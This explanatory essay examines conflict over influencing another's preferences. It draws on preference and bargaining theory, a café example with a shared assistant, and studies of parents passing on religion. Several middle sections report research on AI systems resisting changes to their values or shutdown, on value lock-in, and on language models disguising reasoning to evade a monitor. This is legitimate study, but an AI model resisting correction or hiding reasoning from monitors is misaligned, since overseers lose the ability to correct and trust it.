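# Conflict over who may influence another's preferences

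## What does it mean to have influence over another's preferences?

Influence over another's preferences is the power to change what someone else wants, rather than what that person gets or is allowed to do. Parents have it over their children, and advertisers, preachers and political campaigners seek it over strangers. AI developers have something close to it over the systems they train. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have studied such influence, often under other names, such as preference change, persuasion or power.

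People fight over the power to influence another person's preferences, as when divorced parents fight over a child's religion or rival parties over what voters care about. It is harder to say whether they fight over this power more than over control of their own lives, partly because people use the word "influence" for several different powers.

### Preferences, utility and the personal sphere

A preference is one person's or system's ranking of possible states of the world from better to worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative and belong to somebody. "Ann would rather have tea than coffee this morning" states a preference, but "Ann likes tea" does not, because it makes no comparison. The ranking covers states rather than goods because the worth of a good depends on its use. Someone may prefer a load of wood to a crate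 of bricks if she is cold, but prefer the bricks if she is building a shed. An outcome is the state that comes about once everyone has acted.

Theorists usually require a ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two states, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Real people break both rules, sometimes at a cost. In the standard example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. A dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, which leaves her with her original stamp and 30 cents poorer.

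Utility is a number that represents how high a state ranks in someone's preferences. It doesn't measure pleasure, which is what "utility" meant to earlier economists. If only the order matters, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1. To express how much more a person wants one thing than another, theorists use gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. Suppose Ann prefers Thai food to pizza and pizza to going hungry, and we assign Thai food a utility of 1 and hunger a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between pizza for certain and a 70 per cent chance of Thai food (with a 30 per cent chance of hunger), pizza has a utility of 0.7.

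A person's ranking can also cover matters well beyond her own life, such as how her friends fare, what justice requires and whether a tradition survives. Preferences about others are preferences over what other people do, get or want. They can conflict with the idea of a personal sphere, meaning the matters that, on a given view, a person alone should decide. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gave two everyday examples. If you want pink walls in your house, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly is also your own business, however "nosey" the majority. People draw the boundary of this sphere in different places. Almost nobody objects to a pink bedroom wall, but neighbours might object to a pink house front on a street of white ones. Liberal accounts commonly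 include a person's thoughts and tastes in the sphere.

### Four powers that are easy to confuse

The plainest power is that of deciding one's own outcome. A tenant paints her bedroom, and what she gets follows from what she wants.

Deciding another person's outcome is different from influencing their preferences. A parent who sends a child to bed at eight decides where the child will be at nine, but the child still wants to stay up.

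One person can also change the information another has. A dentist tells a patient that fluoride prevents cavities, and the patient starts buying fluoride toothpaste. The patient has a new belief, but he wanted healthy teeth all along, and he might well go back to his old brand if he stopped believing the dentist.

Finally, one person can change what another wants, and only this power is influence over preferences in the strict sense. A father who plays the piano with his daughter every evening may bring her to love music for its own sake. He does this without correcting any mistake she has made about music, and her love of it may last whatever she later learns about its benefits.

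A model that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1977 distinguishes precisely between informing someone and changing what she wants. In the model, the utility of an option is the average of the utilities of the possible worlds in which the person takes it, weighted by how probable she thinks each world is. Information changes the probabilities but not the utilities of the worlds. Suppose a woman is choosing between a holiday in Florida and a week at home. Florida is worth 10 to her if it is sunny and 0 if there is a hurricane, and home is worth 6. If she thinks the chance of sun is 80 per cent, Florida is worth 8 and she goes. If a friend then shows her a forecast that lowers the chance to 50 per cent, Florida is worth only 5 and she stays home. The forecast has not changed how much she values any of the three outcomes. Now suppose the friend instead changes her preferences by teaching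 her to love her garden, until a week at home is worth 9. She again stays home, even though she still thinks the chance of sun in Florida is 80 per cent.

So an observer cannot tell from a single choice which power someone has used. A better test is to supply the missing facts. Once the forecast is corrected, the woman who was only misinformed books her flight, while the new gardener does not.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, which look like changes of taste, can all be explained by stable preferences together with changes in information, prices and income. If they were right, most apparent influence over preferences would be influence over circumstances or beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to think that preferences do change. Appetites shift with blood sugar, hormones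 and age, people remember having wanted different things, and ideas such as self-restraint or the refinement of taste make little sense if underlying wants never change. The entry adds that models based on changes in belief alone are subject to fairly strong constraints, which casts doubt on whether they can represent every case. The view that preferences change seems better, though many real cases are mixed. For example, an advertisement may tell viewers a car's price and also make them want to be the sort of person who drives it.

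Changing a preference is also imprecise, because whoever changes one is likely to disturb others, in ways they may not have chosen. Suppose a man likes mustard A best, then B, then C, and someone brings him to prefer C to A. His new ranking could be C, A, B or C, B, A. Both put C above A, but they differ on whether he still prefers A to B.

A conflict over information can look like a conflict over preferences even when both sides want the same thing. *Slow persuasion* (2019), a theoretical study of how one party feeds information to another over time, shows that two parties with the same objectives will typically still have a conflict of interest if they start from different beliefs. For example, two parents who both want only their son's health may still fight over what the doctor tells him, because one trusts the doctor and the other does not.

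### Ann, Ben and Cal

One example illustrates these distinctions. Ann and Ben own a café together and share an assistant, Cal, who may be a person or a machine. Cal will make ten decisions that affect them both, such as which beans to buy and which repairs to put off. Each decision is between a cheaper option, which Ann prefers, and a higher-quality one, which Ben prefers. For simplicity, each owner gains one unit of utility from every decision that goes their way and nothing from the rest. Before the decisions begin, Ann and Ben can each try to shape what Cal wants. If Cal comes to care only about low cost, Ann will get her way in all ten decisions, and if Cal comes to care only about quality, Ben will. If Cal comes to care about both, the decisions may be split between them.

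Ann and Ben, the parties, seek influence over the preferences of Cal, the target. Here is what each of the four powers looks like when Ann holds it.

| Power | What Ann does | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding her own outcome | Chooses the chair at her own desk | What Ann gets | What Ben and Cal believe and want |
| Deciding another's outcome | Fixes the dates of Ben's holiday | What Ben gets | What Ben wants |
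| Changing another's information | Shows Cal that the dearer supplier delivers late | What Cal expects from each supplier | How much Cal cares about cost and quality |
| Changing what another wants | Brings Cal to care more about cost than quality | Cal's ranking of states | What Cal believes about the suppliers |

Cal could be a machine, as long as "preference" is meant in the functionalist sense. Philosophers disagree about whether machines have preferences. Those who take preferences to be states of mind tend to say that machines lack them and can only behave as if they had them. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by its role in producing behaviour, ascribe preferences to a machine if the best account of its behaviour requires them. The example requires only that some ranking inside Cal guides the ten choices and that Ann and Ben can alter it. They would alter a human assistant's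 ranking through praise, long conversation and their own example, and a machine's through training or instruction.

If Cal is a machine, Ann and Ben are also its principals, the people on whose behalf it is meant to act. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers usually represent a person's preferences as a utility function over outcomes, try to infer that function from the person's choices, and design the system to maximise it. If there are several principals, the system is meant to maximise some aggregate of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this practice treats preferences as static and complete, when people construct them out of reasons and values and revise them from one context to the next. The objection applies to Ann and Ben as much as to Cal, since a café owner's taste for thrift was also formed somehow.

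### Who shapes whom, and for whom

Influence over preferences comes in three arrangements. In the simplest, one party alone shapes the target's preferences directly. For example, Ann trains Cal by herself while Ben is away for a month. The target may even ask for this influence, as when a smoker asks a friend to help her stop wanting cigarettes.

Often, though, several parties compete to influence the same person's preferences. Suppose Ann praises Cal for every penny saved, while Ben praises Cal for every good cup of coffee. Each has to take into account both Cal and the rival who is trying to shape Cal's preferences. Separated parents are in this position, as are candidates seeking the same person's vote.

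The last arrangement involves somebody who is neither party nor target. Ben smokes, and Ann persuades Cal to want Ben to quit. Ann has given Cal a preference about Ben without changing Ben's own preferences or imposing anything on him. Cal may act on that preference when drawing up the rota, perhaps by leaving Ben no time for a cigarette. This often happens in families. A grandmother who wants a doctor in the family may try to persuade the child's mother and never raise the matter with the child.

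### What social choice theory and bargaining theory study

Two bodies of theory deal with people who want different things but must live with a common result. One is social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as the study of how to turn individuals' preferences, votes or judgments into a collective ranking or decision. Its basic object is a rule that takes everyone's rankings and returns a ranking for the group. Rules that look sensible can give inconsistent results, as Nicolas de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. If a third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third ranks y above z above x, and the last third ranks z above x above y, then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x, so majority voting produces a cycle. Theorists therefore state conditions that a good rule should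 meet and prove which of them can be met together.

One such condition is the Pareto principle, under which one state should rank above another for the group if everyone prefers it. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2000) notes that economists normally expect any reasonable notion of social welfare to satisfy this principle. The principle is hard to dispute when people know what they are choosing, but weaker when they do not. If two men both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off because each overrates his chance of winning, their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

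Another condition protects individuals by making them decisive over certain pairs of states. A person is decisive over two states if the group must rank them as that person does, whatever everyone else wants. For example, Ann has the final say over the color of her own walls if she is decisive over two states that differ only in whether her walls are pink or white. Sen proved that this guarantee can conflict with the Pareto principle even when only two people have it.

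Bargaining theory studies which agreement parties will reach, or ought to reach, when they could all gain from an agreement but favour different ones. The answer depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no bargain. Suppose that without a deal Ann and Ben pull Cal in opposite directions, and Cal dithers until it is too late to make four of the ten decisions. Of the other six, three go Ann's way and three go Ben's. A deal under which Cal makes all ten leaves four more decisions to divide, and any split that gives Ann and Ben at least three each leaves neither worse off than no deal. If Ann could count on five without a deal, and Ben still on three, she would refuse anything below five, and the range of possible deals would narrow in her favour even though her tastes and the number of decisions had not changed.

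### The claim to be tested

The claim is that influence over another's preferences is more disputed than influence over one's own outcomes. "More disputed" could mean that more people object or that they object more strongly, and either can happen without the other. The comparison also changes both the person affected, from someone else to oneself, and the thing influenced, from preferences to outcomes. If people resent Ann's influence over what Cal wants more than her choice of her own desk chair, the reason may simply be that Cal is another person. To isolate the difference between preferences and outcomes, one would compare influence over what Cal wants with influence over what Cal gets.

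There is also reason to doubt that open conflict is the right measure. *Dimensions of power*, from a textbook published by Kwantlen Polytechnic University (KPU) in Canada, summarises a scheme that draws on the theorist Steven Lukes and distinguishes winning an open conflict, keeping an issue out of debate, and getting one's way by influencing what others prefer. In KPU's account of the last category, the powerful can avoid a clash of interests altogether by shaping what other people desire. If Ann succeeds completely with Cal before Ben notices, nobody at the café will be arguing, and her influence would seem undisputed if we only counted quarrels.

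## Why does such influence tend to cause conflict?

Ann and Ben have more reason to fight over what Cal wants than over any single purchase. Cal's preferences will guide many choices, and a change to them may last. They also can't fully suit both Ann and Ben if the two want opposite things, and Cal may oppose changing them.

### Reach

Ann gains at most one unit of utility by deciding one of the ten purchases herself, but she can gain much more by deciding what Cal wants. Suppose Cal is initially indifferent between cost and quality and tosses a coin for each purchase, so each owner can expect five decisions to go their way. If Ann gets Cal to care only about cost, her expected total rises from five to ten and Ben's falls from five to zero.

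Cal's preferences also affect choices that nobody has thought of yet. Ann could instruct Cal to buy the cheaper beans, but that wouldn't help Cal choose a plumber if the dishwasher flooded the kitchen. If Cal wants to save money, Cal will call the cheaper plumber without asking anyone. Influencing Cal's preferences is therefore more useful to Ann than giving instructions, and harder for Ben to guard against, since he can't negotiate in advance over choices he doesn't expect.

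The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied the same reasoning to machines. He imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then uses all its abilities against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Likewise, someone who loses influence over a target can lose the target's help and also face its opposition.

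Some preferences, such as one for the window seat, have very little reach. Reach also depends on how much the target gets to decide. If Ann and Ben make eight of the ten decisions themselves, Cal's preferences are worth at most two units to either of them.

### Rivalry

If Ann wants to drink tea and Ben wants to drink coffee, both can have what they want. But if Ann wants Cal to prefer tea and Ben wants Cal to prefer coffee, they cannot both succeed, because Cal cannot prefer each drink to the other. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A person's ranking of two options is rival in this sense whenever two parties want it to run in opposite directions.

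Ann and Ben could compromise by having Cal be indifferent, or prefer tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. But however they divide Cal's ten decisions, their gains add up to ten units, so each extra unit for Ann is one fewer for Ben. Their rivalry disappears only if they want compatible things, for example if Ann wants Cal to be punctual and Ben wants Cal to love jazz.

Rivalry can cause trouble even among parties who all benefit from agreeing. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) describes simulated agents that plant and eat berries of several colours. Each agent would rather eat any berry than none, but they differ in which colour they like best. They can settle on one colour to plant, but any choice benefits one group more than the others, which causes tension between the groups. Ann and Ben's shared assistant poses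 a similar problem because, like the agents' convention, it has to serve parties with different tastes.

### Resistance

Cal may object as well. People judge a proposed change to their preferences by the preferences they have now, and by that standard the change usually looks bad. In the standard example, described in the LessWrong article *Preference stability*, someone offers Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered, a pill that will make him want to kill. He refuses because he expects that he would then murder people, which he now thinks is bad, even though he would approve of the killings afterwards.

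Suppose an agent ranks its possible plans by a utility function V, and someone proposes replacing V with W. Assume that the same plans are available either way, with the same results. If the agent keeps V, it will choose the plan *a* that scores highest on V. If it switches, it will choose the plan *b* that scores highest on W. No plan scores higher on V than *a* does, so V(*a*) ≥ V(*b*). By the agent's present standard, switching therefore never helps, and it does harm whenever V(*b*) < V(*a*). For example, if Cal now cares only about quality, keeping that preference leads to ten high-quality choices, and switching to thrift leads to none.

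*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. One is to preserve their own utility functions. In his talk, Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A system might have a peculiar goal that refers to its own utility function, or it might delete parts of that function to save memory. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, matters more for conflict. An agent may gain by acquiring a taste for revenge, even revenge that leaves it worse off, because others who know about it will be less likely to attack. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that a plan has the same results whatever the agent wants, whereas here others treat the agent differently once its preferences change.

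Resistance also varies in strength. If Ann's proposal would change only one of Cal's ten choices, Cal loses one unit by Cal's current ranking and might agree in exchange for a longer holiday worth two. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* notes that people sometimes seem happy to let their final values drift, and that their goals can be inconsistent or unknown even to themselves. Someone who is unsure what she wants has less reason to refuse a change.

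The philosophers Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality, which means taking the means to one's ends, does not require anyone to preserve a goal, because an agent that drops a goal never fails at a goal it still has. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic tested this claim with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She does not press it, and on the second day the wall is unfinished but she no longer wants it blue, so on the paper's view she has made no mistake. The critic replied that she made one on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and chose not to press the button that would have kept her working on it.

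The critic seems right about goals like Gandhi's. Gandhi wants people to stay alive, which is different from wanting his future wishes to come true, whatever they turn out to be. Another participant noted that an agent that wanted only the latter would gladly swap its goals for very easy ones. Such a target would put up little resistance to Ann or Ben. Rhyss also narrows the claim by accepting that an AI system could have other reasons to keep its goals.

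There is some evidence that existing AI systems disfavour changes to their values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how much utility language models assigned to futures in which their ranking of certain outcomes had reversed. Larger models were less inclined to accept substantial changes. The paper cautions that this does not show models actively resisting. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), however, cites work from 2024 that observed resistance in Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

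### Persistence

Once Cal cares only about cost, Cal's resistance to further changes in preference works in Ann's favour. Cal now judges proposals by how much money they save, so Ben's attempt to restore an interest in quality looks to Cal like a change for the worse. If Ann trains Cal while Ben is away for a month, Ben will return to find them both opposed to him. Each owner therefore has a reason to influence Cal first, and the race to do so may harm them both.

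How much this matters depends on how long the new preference lasts. Suppose it is certain to govern the first of ten decisions and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving from each decision to the next. On average, it will govern 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5, of the ten. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the average falls to about 2. People therefore have much less reason to fight over a fad than over a conviction, even if both would favour the same purchases today.

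A preference can also outlast the person who has it. According to *Preference stability*, an agent with a goal has reason to create only other agents with similar goals. If Cal trains the café's next assistant, that assistant may well be thrifty too. Religious converts can likewise bring up their children in the new faith.

*The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that an advanced AI's values would be permanently locked in by default, because any change would run counter to the values it is already pursuing. It gives two reasons why people might still need to change a system's goals later. Their first idea of what those goals should be may turn out to be mistaken, and a more powerful successor may replace the system, with the goals reinterpreted in the process. The second reason also casts some doubt on how perfect the lock-in would be, since even a party that won complete influence over the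 first system could find that the successor had slightly different goals.

### How this compares with control over one's own outcomes

Influence over preferences could cause more conflict because more people have a stake in it, their stakes are larger, or no arrangement can satisfy everyone. The table compares three things Ann might decide, using these three criteria.

| What Ann decides | Who has a stake | How much is at stake for the owners | Can both owners get what they want? |
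|---|---|---|---|
| What she drinks | Ann | One drink, for Ann only | Yes, Ben chooses his own drink |
| One of Cal's ten purchases | Ann, Ben and Cal | One unit each | No |
| What Cal wants | Ann, Ben, Cal and anyone Cal later trains | Up to ten units each | Not fully, if they want opposite rankings |

When the choice is about one of Cal's purchases rather than Ann's drink, more people are involved and the owners' claims become incompatible, although Ann has not touched anyone's preferences. The rivalry therefore arises because Ann and Ben share an assistant, and it would arise over outcomes too. Moving from one purchase to Cal's preferences multiplies the stakes by up to ten. It also gives Cal a new reason to object, since Cal may mind a change of preferences more than an unwelcome order.

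Ann could also gain ten units by deciding all ten purchases herself instead of leaving them to Cal. Power over outcomes can be just as contentious as influence over preferences if it is broad enough. But Ann would then have to make every decision, including the ones she had not foreseen, whereas if Cal became thrifty, she would not need to supervise the purchases.

People sometimes contest even outcomes in another person's own life. Suppose Ann likes a glass of wine after closing time and Ben believes that drinking alcohol is wrong. If her drinking the wine makes her better off by one unit and him worse off by two, both have a stake in what she drinks, and they cannot both get what they want. Families have fallen out over what a daughter wears and whom she marries.

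Still, Ann's wine becomes a source of conflict only if Ben cares about her private affairs. He can care what Cal wants without any such interest in other people, because Cal's purchases would affect both him and Ann even if they cared only about their own profits and comfort. Influence over preferences therefore differs from control over one's own outcomes partly in the number and size of the stakes, and partly in how the conflict arises.

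The two kinds of dispute also differ in what happens if talks fail. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argues that norms such as "mind your own business" let each person go home and do their own thing. This gives them a stable disagreement point, or outcome to fall back on, provided that the home is safe from whatever happened in the negotiation. If Ann and Ben cannot agree about wine, Ann can drink the wine she prefers at home. They have no such fallback if they cannot agree about what Cal should want, because both will have to live with whatever Cal ends up wanting, or with Cal's indecision.

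### The case that influence helps people get along

Shaping one another's preferences may also make people fight less. *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) calls preference changes a mechanism for cooperation, because two agents with the same preferences over the state of the world will get along more easily. Critch thinks that people's preferences tend to harmonise with those of people nearby, and that this does much to hold society together.

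In the café example, Ann and Ben's combined utility from the ten decisions is ten while they want opposite things. If Ann brings Ben to prefer low cost too, each decision can please them both, and the total rises to twenty. But judged by his old preferences, Ben loses all ten decisions. He therefore has good reason to refuse the change beforehand, even if he would be glad of it afterwards. Whether his later satisfaction should count in favour of the change is open to dispute.

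Critch's wording matters because sharing preferences over states of the world is different from sharing tastes. If Ben acquires Ann's liking for the desk by the window, he wants to sit there himself rather than have Ann sit there, and the two have a new quarrel.

Critch also describes letting someone else change your preferences as a profound kind of vulnerability, and notes that people have no agreed rule for when to do it. Bayes' theorem specifies how far new evidence should change someone's beliefs, but there is no comparable rule for how far Ann's love of thrift should change Ben's preferences. Critch doubts that the harmonising he describes happens optimally. His account of how societies work is plausible but conjectural, and he knows of no satisfying comprehensive study of whether people become like those closest to them.

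Some philosophers think we should be especially wary of changes in ourselves that other people cause. Farbod Akhlaghi, for example, argued in 2022 that we should generally keep out of our friends' life-changing choices unless they ask for our advice. Opponents say influence from others deserves no more suspicion than change from within.

One argument is that it is hard to tell a person's own preferences from those that came from outside influence. A young woman may feel that her wish to go to university is her own and that her boyfriend's plea for her to stay at home is interference, but she probably absorbed the wish from parents and teachers years earlier. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, take a similar view of where preferences come from, and add that people increasingly form them through interaction with AI systems. If nearly all preferences began with outside influence,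 knowing that one came from outside tells us little about whether it is good to have.

Another argument is that the examples that make influence look sinister may be troubling for other reasons. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a "deferential wife" who wears the clothes her husband likes, entertains his guests and moves house for his career. Her life sounds bleak, but that may be because she has a selfish husband and hardly any friends, rather than because she is open to influence. She might be better off with more people influencing her. Friends also shape each other to some extent, so people who guarded against every outside influence would have trouble making friends.

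These arguments weaken the idea that influence is wrong merely because it comes from someone else. But they concern whether Cal should be open to change, not whether Ann's or Ben's influence should prevail. Ann also stands to gain from what Cal comes to want, which is a reason to be wary of her whether or not she is an outsider. A friend who recommends a novel usually doesn't stand to gain in this way.

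### When shaping reduces conflict

Influence is more likely to reduce conflict if the party who has it benefits from cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which two AI agents played repeated games and one, the "shaper", learned to steer how the other learned. They played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The researchers changed only the shaper's payoffs, so that mutual cooperation became its best result. All the runs with a shaper then ended in mutual cooperation, with average rewards of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for the other agent.

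In another game, the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together but can play safe by hunting hare alone. Without a shaper, 90 per cent of the runs ended with both agents hunting hare. Shaping could overcome this failure too, although each shaping experiment had only five runs. The shaper altered what the other agent learned to do rather than the payoffs it was pursuing, so this is at most an analogy for changing what someone wants. The choice of payoffs also matters, because in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma a shaper does best if it defects and the other agent cooperates, which would give it a reason to exploit the other agent.

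Conflict also depends on the target's own attitude to the change. A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes has a second-order preference, a preference about her preferences. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) treats many preference changes as conflicts between an initial preference and another that takes priority over it, such as a moral commitment. It models these conflicts by ranking the preferences themselves, as Sen suggested. If Cal already wishes to be less extravagant, Ann's influence helps Cal achieve that, and Cal has no reason to resist. Ben may still object, since he loses the same purchases whether or not Cal welcomed the change.

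Designers might also build a machine that accepts changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to alter an AI system's goal so that the system accepts updates and shutdown requests while pursuing it. In simple grid worlds, agents trained in the standard way resisted correction, and altering their goals prevented this. The researchers also found that changing only the prompt could greatly reduce how often language models disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

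If Cal accepted every update, its conflict with its owners would end, but the conflict between Ann and Ben could get worse. If either of them can rewrite Cal at any time, Cal will want whatever the last person to rewrite it wanted. Cal could also still keep its goals by changing its owners' minds about whether to correct it. Critch therefore thinks that a correctable system must both let people change it and leave them free to decide whether to do so.

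Ann and Ben can also lower the stakes by limiting how much Cal decides and for how long. If they reset Cal to indifference after every second decision, either of them can gain at most two purchases by winning Cal over once.

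## What do studies of people show about these conflicts?

Parents are the best-studied example of people who try to influence what someone else wants. They put years of effort into it, and some of it is on record, including whom they marry and what they are willing to fight a school over.

### Why parents want children like themselves

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, modelled how parents pass on traits such as patience or an attitude to risk. They assumed that parents care about their children but judge a child's life by their own preferences, which they called "imperfect empathy". A devout mother, for example, can predict that her son would spend his Sundays hiking if he grew up secular, and she may know that he would enjoy it. But she ranks church above hiking for him, as she would for herself, so she thinks he would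 be worse off.

So parents want to pass on their own preferences. The mother judges a change in her son's preferences by her current ranking, just as Cal would judge a change in Cal's own, and it usually looks bad to her. She might still prefer a secular son if employers discriminated against devout people, because he would get a better job. She cares what her son wants even if his Sundays never affect hers, whereas Ann cared about Cal's preferences only because Cal's purchases affected her.

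In the simplest version of the model, each child has one parent and there are two possible traits, such as devout and secular. The parent passes on her trait directly with probability d, which rises with her effort. If she fails, the child copies a random person, who has her trait with probability q, the share of the population with that trait. The child therefore takes the parent's trait with probability d + (1 − d)q. If d is 0.4 and 30 per cent of people are devout, a devout mother has a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 chance of having a devout child, compared with 0.3 if she makes no effort.

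A secular parent gains less from the same effort, because most children whom secular parents fail to influence turn out secular anyway. With 70 per cent of people secular, raising d from zero to 0.4 lifts the chance of a secular child from 0.7 to 0.82, a gain of 12 percentage points compared with the devout mother's 28. In general, each unit of d raises a parent's chance by 1 − q, so parents in a minority have more reason to try to influence their children.

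If the burden of effort grows with the square of d and both groups care equally about having children like themselves, the best d is proportional to 1 − q. So if devout parents choose 0.4, secular parents choose 0.4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.17. The extra effort by minority parents is why minorities survive in this model. It raises the devout share from 30 to about 35 per cent in the next generation, and the share keeps rising until the two groups are equal in size.

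That conclusion depends on parents being able to succeed without outside help. Bisin and Verdier also consider a case in which a parent's effort works only if the first outsider the child meets shares the parent's trait. Parents in a small minority then have little reason to try, because their effort would usually be wasted. As a result, one of the two traits can disappear.

Parents have good reason to care who teaches their children, because they are more likely to pass on their preferences if they can choose the outsiders their children meet. Suppose a son absorbs his mother's devotion with probability 0.8, but it lasts only if the neighbour, teacher or classmate he meets is devout too. If half of the people around him are devout, the probability that he absorbs it and it lasts, d, is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If his mother moves him to a school where three-quarters are devout, d rises to 0.6, and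 his overall chance of being devout rises from 0.58 to 0.72.

Bisin and Verdier conclude that when both groups make an effort, some of it cancels out and is wasted. In the example, devout parents could cut d from 0.40 to 0.23 and secular parents could cut it from 0.17 to zero, and the devout share would still rise to 35 per cent. But fewer children would take after their own parents. A devout mother's chance of a devout child would fall from 58 to 46 per cent, and a secular parent's chance of a secular child from 75 to 70 per cent. Parents in the model care only about their own child and have already chosen the effort that is best for them, so this truce would not suit them. It would suit parents who care about the size of their group.

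### Religion and marriage in the United States

Parents can influence a child through their choice of spouse. Bisin and Verdier (2000), in *Beyond the Melting Pot*, argued that members of minorities search harder for spouses from their own group and put more into raising their children in its ways. Bisin, Topa and Verdier (2004), in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States*, estimated a model of this kind using American adults' answers to the General Social Survey from 1972 to 1996.

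In the survey, 92 per cent of the children of two Protestants were Protestant. Of the children with one Protestant and one Catholic parent, 51 per cent were Protestant, 31 per cent Catholic and 17 per cent neither. People also married within their faith far more often than they would have by chance. Catholics made up 4 per cent of the sample in Tennessee, but 66 per cent of them had married other Catholics. In Illinois, Jews made up less than 2 per cent of the sample, and 91 per cent of them had married other Jews.

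The marriage part of the model resembles the formula for children. A person makes an effort to find a spouse in a circle restricted to her own faith. If she doesn't find one there, she marries someone at random from the people still looking. If a Catholic has a 60 per cent chance of marrying within Catholic circles and a tenth of the people still looking are Catholic, her chance of a Catholic husband is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. In the model, she makes this effort because two Catholic parents are better able to raise a Catholic child.

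Bisin and colleagues inferred how much more members of each group valued having a child of their own faith than a child of another from how marriages varied across 23 states with different religious mixes. They called this difference "intolerance", though it concerns parents' own children and not their neighbours. "Others" in the table are mostly people with no religion.

| Parent's group | Child Protestant | Child Catholic | Child Jewish | Child "Other" |
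|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestants | – | 125 | 121 | 32 |
| Catholics | 153 | – | 15 | 12 |
| Jews | 501 | 526 | – | 526 |
| Others | 106 | 166 | about 1 | – |

One unit is the cost to a couple of raising their child's chance of keeping their faith by 12 percentage points, when half the population shares that faith. If this takes two hours a week for ten years, and an hour is worth $20 to $40, a unit is worth roughly $20,000 to $40,000. Jewish parents would then value their child staying Jewish at $10 million to $20 million.

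Those sums are hard to take literally, and Bisin and colleagues offer one reason they may be too high. The model assumes every group faces the same costs. If Jews could meet Jewish partners more easily than the model supposes, their high rate of marriage within the faith would make their preference for it look stronger than it was. A safer conclusion is that parents in all three religious groups cared a good deal about their children's religion.

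The estimates only partly support the idea that minorities try harder to pass on their faith. When Jews are a small minority, Jewish couples pass on their faith directly about 90 per cent of the time, compared with a little over two-thirds for Protestant or Catholic couples in the same position. But the estimated effort of Protestants and Catholics rises with their share of the population until that share reaches about three-quarters, then falls. Small groups seem to find it much harder to pass on their faith, which partly offsets their stronger reason to try. Bisin and colleagues still conclude that minorities try harder than majorities, but the estimates for Jewish families fit this better than those for Protestants and Catholics.

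They also simulated what would happen if these preferences never changed. When the simulation started with the religious make-up of Illinois or New York, everyone eventually became Jewish. With that of California or Texas, about 90 per cent became Protestant and the rest "Other". These changes took up to 45 generations. The simulation shows how much a population's long-run preferences could depend on its starting make-up and on what parents want for their children, but the researchers did not offer it as a forecast.

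The model fits the marriages well but the children's religions less well. It predicts that 52 per cent of children with one Protestant and one "Other" parent will be Protestant, but the survey found 71 per cent. The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that people marry within their faith because couples who do so share an outlook and are less likely to divorce. It fitted less well than their own model, but well enough for them to accept that it may partly explain why people marry within their faith.

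A woman who marries within her faith to have a devout child is seeking influence over someone else's preferences. If she does so because she wants a husband to pray with, she is arranging her own life. The same wedding serves both purposes, so counting such weddings cannot show which matters more to her.

Mixed couples look most like Ann and Ben, since the parents may want their child to have opposite rankings. But the model leaves out their rivalry, giving each parent in a mixed marriage the same fixed chance of passing on a faith, however hard either tries. The estimates therefore give some idea of how much people will do to avoid a rival at home, but not of how such rivals behave. Some churches try to settle the children's religion before the wedding. Under the Catholic Church's 1983 code of law, a Catholic who wants permission to marry a Christian of another church must promise to bring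 up the children as Catholics.

### A new curriculum in China

Children also learn from teachers, and a government can tell teachers what to teach. Between 2004 and 2010, nearly all of China's provinces introduced new high-school textbooks. The education ministry had said that schooling should give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates to find out whether the new politics textbooks had changed their views.

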